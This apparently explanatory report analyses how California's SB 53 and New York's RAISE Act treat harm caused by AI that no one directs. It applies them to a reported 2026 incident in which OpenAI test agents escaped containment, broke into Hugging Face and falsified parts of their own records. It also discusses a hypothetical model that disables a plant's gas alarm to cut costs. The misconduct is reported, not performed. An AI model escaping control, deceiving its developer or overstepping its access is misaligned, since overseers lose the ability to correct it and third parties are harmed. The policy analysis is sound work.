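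## How do laws describe harm by an AI that no one directs?

On 10 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI stopped its tests, a California official told state legislators that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI safety law. Mission Local identifies him as Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives such reports. The law covers unsupervised AI conduct, so the attack seems at first to be the kind of case its drafters had in mind.

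### The clauses of SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to frontier models and the companies that train them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The law leaves out PlugX, landmines and probably the laboratory worm, which ran on a small model.

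The central term is "catastrophic risk". Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

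- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The conduct clause and the evasion clause cover different cases. If an extortionist deliberately releases an agent he can't recall and it attacks hospitals, the attacks fit the conduct clause, but the agent hasn't evaded his control because he gave it up. The evasion clause doesn't require a crime, so it would cover a model that escapes its developer's systems and accidentally causes a disaster.

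The conduct clause doesn't specify which human must be absent, whereas the evasion clause names the developer and the user. A court could infer that supervision by anyone counts, including a criminal. If so, the conduct clause wouldn't cover a $2 billion cyberattack in which someone closely directs a frontier model. The state might still argue that the model evaded its developer's control if the criminal had used prompts to get around its safeguards.

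The act excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices, however large, does not count as damage to property.

Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", which is a separate term. They have 15 days from discovering one, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

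- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

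The act does not define "loss of control", although the EU's Code of Practice does. Only the act's deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that late amendments made to address opponents' concerns limited certain categories to incidents that cause harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the act aims to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. A reporting duty that applies mostly after deaths and injuries will produce little of that evidence.

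### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The governor signed it on 19 December, after negotiating changes that she signed into law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table compares the June text, listed as the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the final text, listed as its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The final text copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

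| | June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| What humans fail to provide | Meaningful intervention | Meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Conduct | Any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if a human did it | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it |
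| Evading control | Not a separate ground | A separate ground |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The final version has a lower casualty figure but is narrower than the June version in other ways. Suppose an operator watches an agent wreck a company's records for an hour, understands what is happening, and does nothing. The June wording covers the agent's conduct because nobody intervened. The final wording comes closer to a test of human control, so the company could reply that a person was supervising.

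The shorter list of crimes may also exclude some harms. If an agent with legitimate access to a dam's controls recklessly floods a valley and destroys $2 billion of property, it has committed no theft, and using its own access is probably not a cyberattack. The June version would have covered the flood as long as reckless destruction is a crime.

### "If the conduct had been committed by a human"

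Both states compare the machine with a person, so a court doesn't have to decide whether software can intend anything. However, murder, extortion and theft all depend partly on what the offender had in mind. Killing someone isn't murder without malice, and driving off in someone else's car isn't theft if the driver believed it was his.

Suppose a frontier model runs a chemical plant unsupervised, with orders to cut costs. A gas alarm keeps triggering expensive shutdowns, so the model disables it. A leak then kills 60 people. Whether a human manager who did the same would have committed murder depends on how much of the model's situation the court assumes the manager shared.

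If the court attributes only the model's outward acts to the hypothetical human, disabling the alarm and causing the deaths is enough, so every fatal mistake would count as murder. That is hard to reconcile with a list of crimes that includes murder but not manslaughter. If the court instead requires proof that the model itself had malice, the comparison with a human serves no purpose. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which also counts against requiring that proof.

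A more sensible approach is to give the imaginary manager the model's information as well as its conduct, and then infer his intent as a jury would. Juries can't look inside human minds either, so they rely on evidence of planning, concealment and ignored warnings. If the model's logs contained an estimate that people would probably die, a manager who went ahead would have shown conscious disregard for life, which can be murder in California. If the logs contained nothing about leaks, the manager might be guilty of manslaughter at most, and the conduct clause would not apply. New York's June version would probably have covered both cases, because it required only recklessness or gross negligence.

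This approach resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but it has a weakness that did not arise in his chess example: models make mistakes that people rarely make. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test apparently treated two real software developers as part of an exercise. A jury would not believe a person who claimed to have made that mistake, but the model may really have made it. A court would have to decide whether the imaginary human makes the same mistakes as the machine. If he does, the confusion excuses the machine's conduct, and if he doesn't, the court ascribes an intent that the evidence about the machine may not support.

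Most of this difficulty does not apply to cyberattacks, because the wording lists them separately from the crimes that need the comparison. But neither state defines "cyberattack", so a developer could argue that an attack requires a hostile purpose.

### What makes oversight meaningful

Neither state defines "meaningful" either. Without that word, a company could defeat the conduct clause by putting one employee in front of a screen.

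Oversight can be meaningful for one kind of harm and not for another. For example, an engineer might watch a live feed of messages between hundreds of agents. He can see every message, but by the time he has understood one, thousands more have passed. He might notice if the agents went silent, so he provides some oversight of breakdowns, but he provides no oversight of an attack that the agents plan in their messages.

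A person who approves everything is harder to judge. Suppose an agent sends an employee 240 requests in an eight-hour shift, or one every two minutes. If she needs six minutes to understand a request, she can properly check only 80, a third of them. A record of 240 approvals proves little, since the agent may have made only reasonable requests. A better test would be to include some requests she ought to refuse and count how many she catches.

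A court could reasonably ask whether the person could have changed the outcome. To do so, the person would need enough information and time, the authority to refuse, and some willingness to use that authority. By that standard, the attackers' brief approvals in the 2025 spying campaign were meaningful oversight.

An alarm alone does not amount to human supervision. California alleges that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and reached an external chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If no person saw the alert during those two hours, it is hard to say the agent was supervised.

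Under this wording, a developer may escape the conduct clause by arguing that its staff were providing meaningful oversight. But that argument comes close to admitting that the staff could have prevented the harm, which would help anyone suing the developer for negligence.

### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 53

The table applies the elements of catastrophic risk to the attack of July 2026.

| Element | Does the break-in meet it? |
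|---|---|
| A frontier model, in the course of its developer's work | Almost certainly; the act covers development and internal use as well as release |
| No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Probably, from 11 to 13 July |
| A cyberattack | Yes |
| Evading the developer's control | Probably, since the agents got round the barriers meant to contain them |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | No |
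| More than $1 billion of property damage | No sign of it |
| A foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on that scale | Disputable |

OpenAI's monitoring tools and on-call staff were not tracking the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could contest the second row by pointing to these tools and staff, who had looked into an earlier alert on 27 June, but oversight of an earlier run could not have stopped the attack.

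The damage is far below SB 53's threshold. The law counts intangible property, so stolen data could qualify, but IBTimes UK reports that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or data.

The last row is less clear, because a catastrophic risk is a danger and not an event. Hundreds of agents that can break into one company might also be able to break into a hospital network or a payment system. OpenAI could therefore have been running a catastrophic risk in July without causing a catastrophe. In that case, it had to assess and manage the risk under its own published framework and send summaries of its assessments to the state. It had to report the attack only if the attack was also a critical safety incident.

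The attack does not fit the first three categories of critical safety incident because nobody was killed or injured and no catastrophe occurred. It comes much closer to fitting the deception category, since some agents falsified parts of their own records and evaded OpenAI's controls. The statute excludes deception only in evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", although Mission Local describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. ExploitGym tests hacking ability, not whether agents will deceive their developer. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it did.

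Snow gave his assessment on 10 August, before METR and OpenAI published their detailed accounts later that month. He was right about deaths and damage, but his conclusion about deception is less secure because the best evidence of it was not yet public.

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some threshold is reasonable, but this one is so high that incidents at Anthropic and Meta also fell below it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the act amended to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack and does not require an injury, but a duty to monitor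 for such conduct would not by itself oblige developers to report it.

New York's June 2025 text would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in. It covered a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which is close to an unsanctioned action, if the behaviour also provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI connected its alert to the break-in on 20 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July. The final version of the text dropped the category for autonomous behaviour.

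### Liability when nobody gave the order

SB 53 penalises large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for failing to publish required documents, report an incident or follow their own safety frameworks, or for making misleading statements about risk. It does not make anyone pay for the harm a catastrophe causes. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The final version of New York's law gives victims no right to sue either. Both laws leave other legal duties in place, so victims would mainly have to seek compensation under older law.

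Criminal law is a poor fit for these incidents. Robert Morris's conviction rested on his intention to get into other people's computers, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended to get into Hugging Face's. Civil law fits better because a court can look beyond the attack to earlier decisions about training, safeguards and internet access.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, deliberately removed safeguards for testing, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. On this theory, the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and it does not matter that nobody ordered it. A coalition of state attorneys general had taken a similar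 position in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

OpenAI has described the incident as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible, because people chose the test conditions but not the attack. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson objects that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Singling out OpenAI may be unfair enforcement, but the objection could also help the state's case, because it is easier to show that a lab should have foreseen a danger if every lab knows about it.

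The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, operator and tester, but these roles can belong to different organisations. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Anthropic and OpenAI had developed the models, but the institute ran the test. A developer is best placed to know about a model's reckless tendencies, while the operator decides what the model can reach and who watches it. Under ordinary negligence law, a court could find either or both at fault.

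The two state laws are less flexible because their duties fall only on developers. If an outside tester lost control of an agent and people died, the developer would have to report the incident once it found out, but the tester would not have to unless it had trained a frontier model itself.

A developer may try to blame someone or something else for the harm. New York's June text protected developers from responsibility for harm by an "intervening human actor" unless all of these were true: the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. It gave no similar protection for harm by an intervening machine. The final version drops this rule but still allows a large developer to argue that another "person, entity, or factor"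 was responsible. A lawyer might stretch "factor" to include the model's own decision, though the obvious reply is that the developer built the model.

Independent audits may offer developers a better defence. Under laws that California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, an audit is voluntary but can help reduce a company's liability for harm by its AI, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An executive order nine days later included the possibility of stationing independent verifiers at AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". An audit in spring is weak evidence that anyone was watching the agents on a particular night in July. Verifiers on site could check directly whether anyone was watching, and a kill switch would help only if somebody noticed the problem in time to use it.
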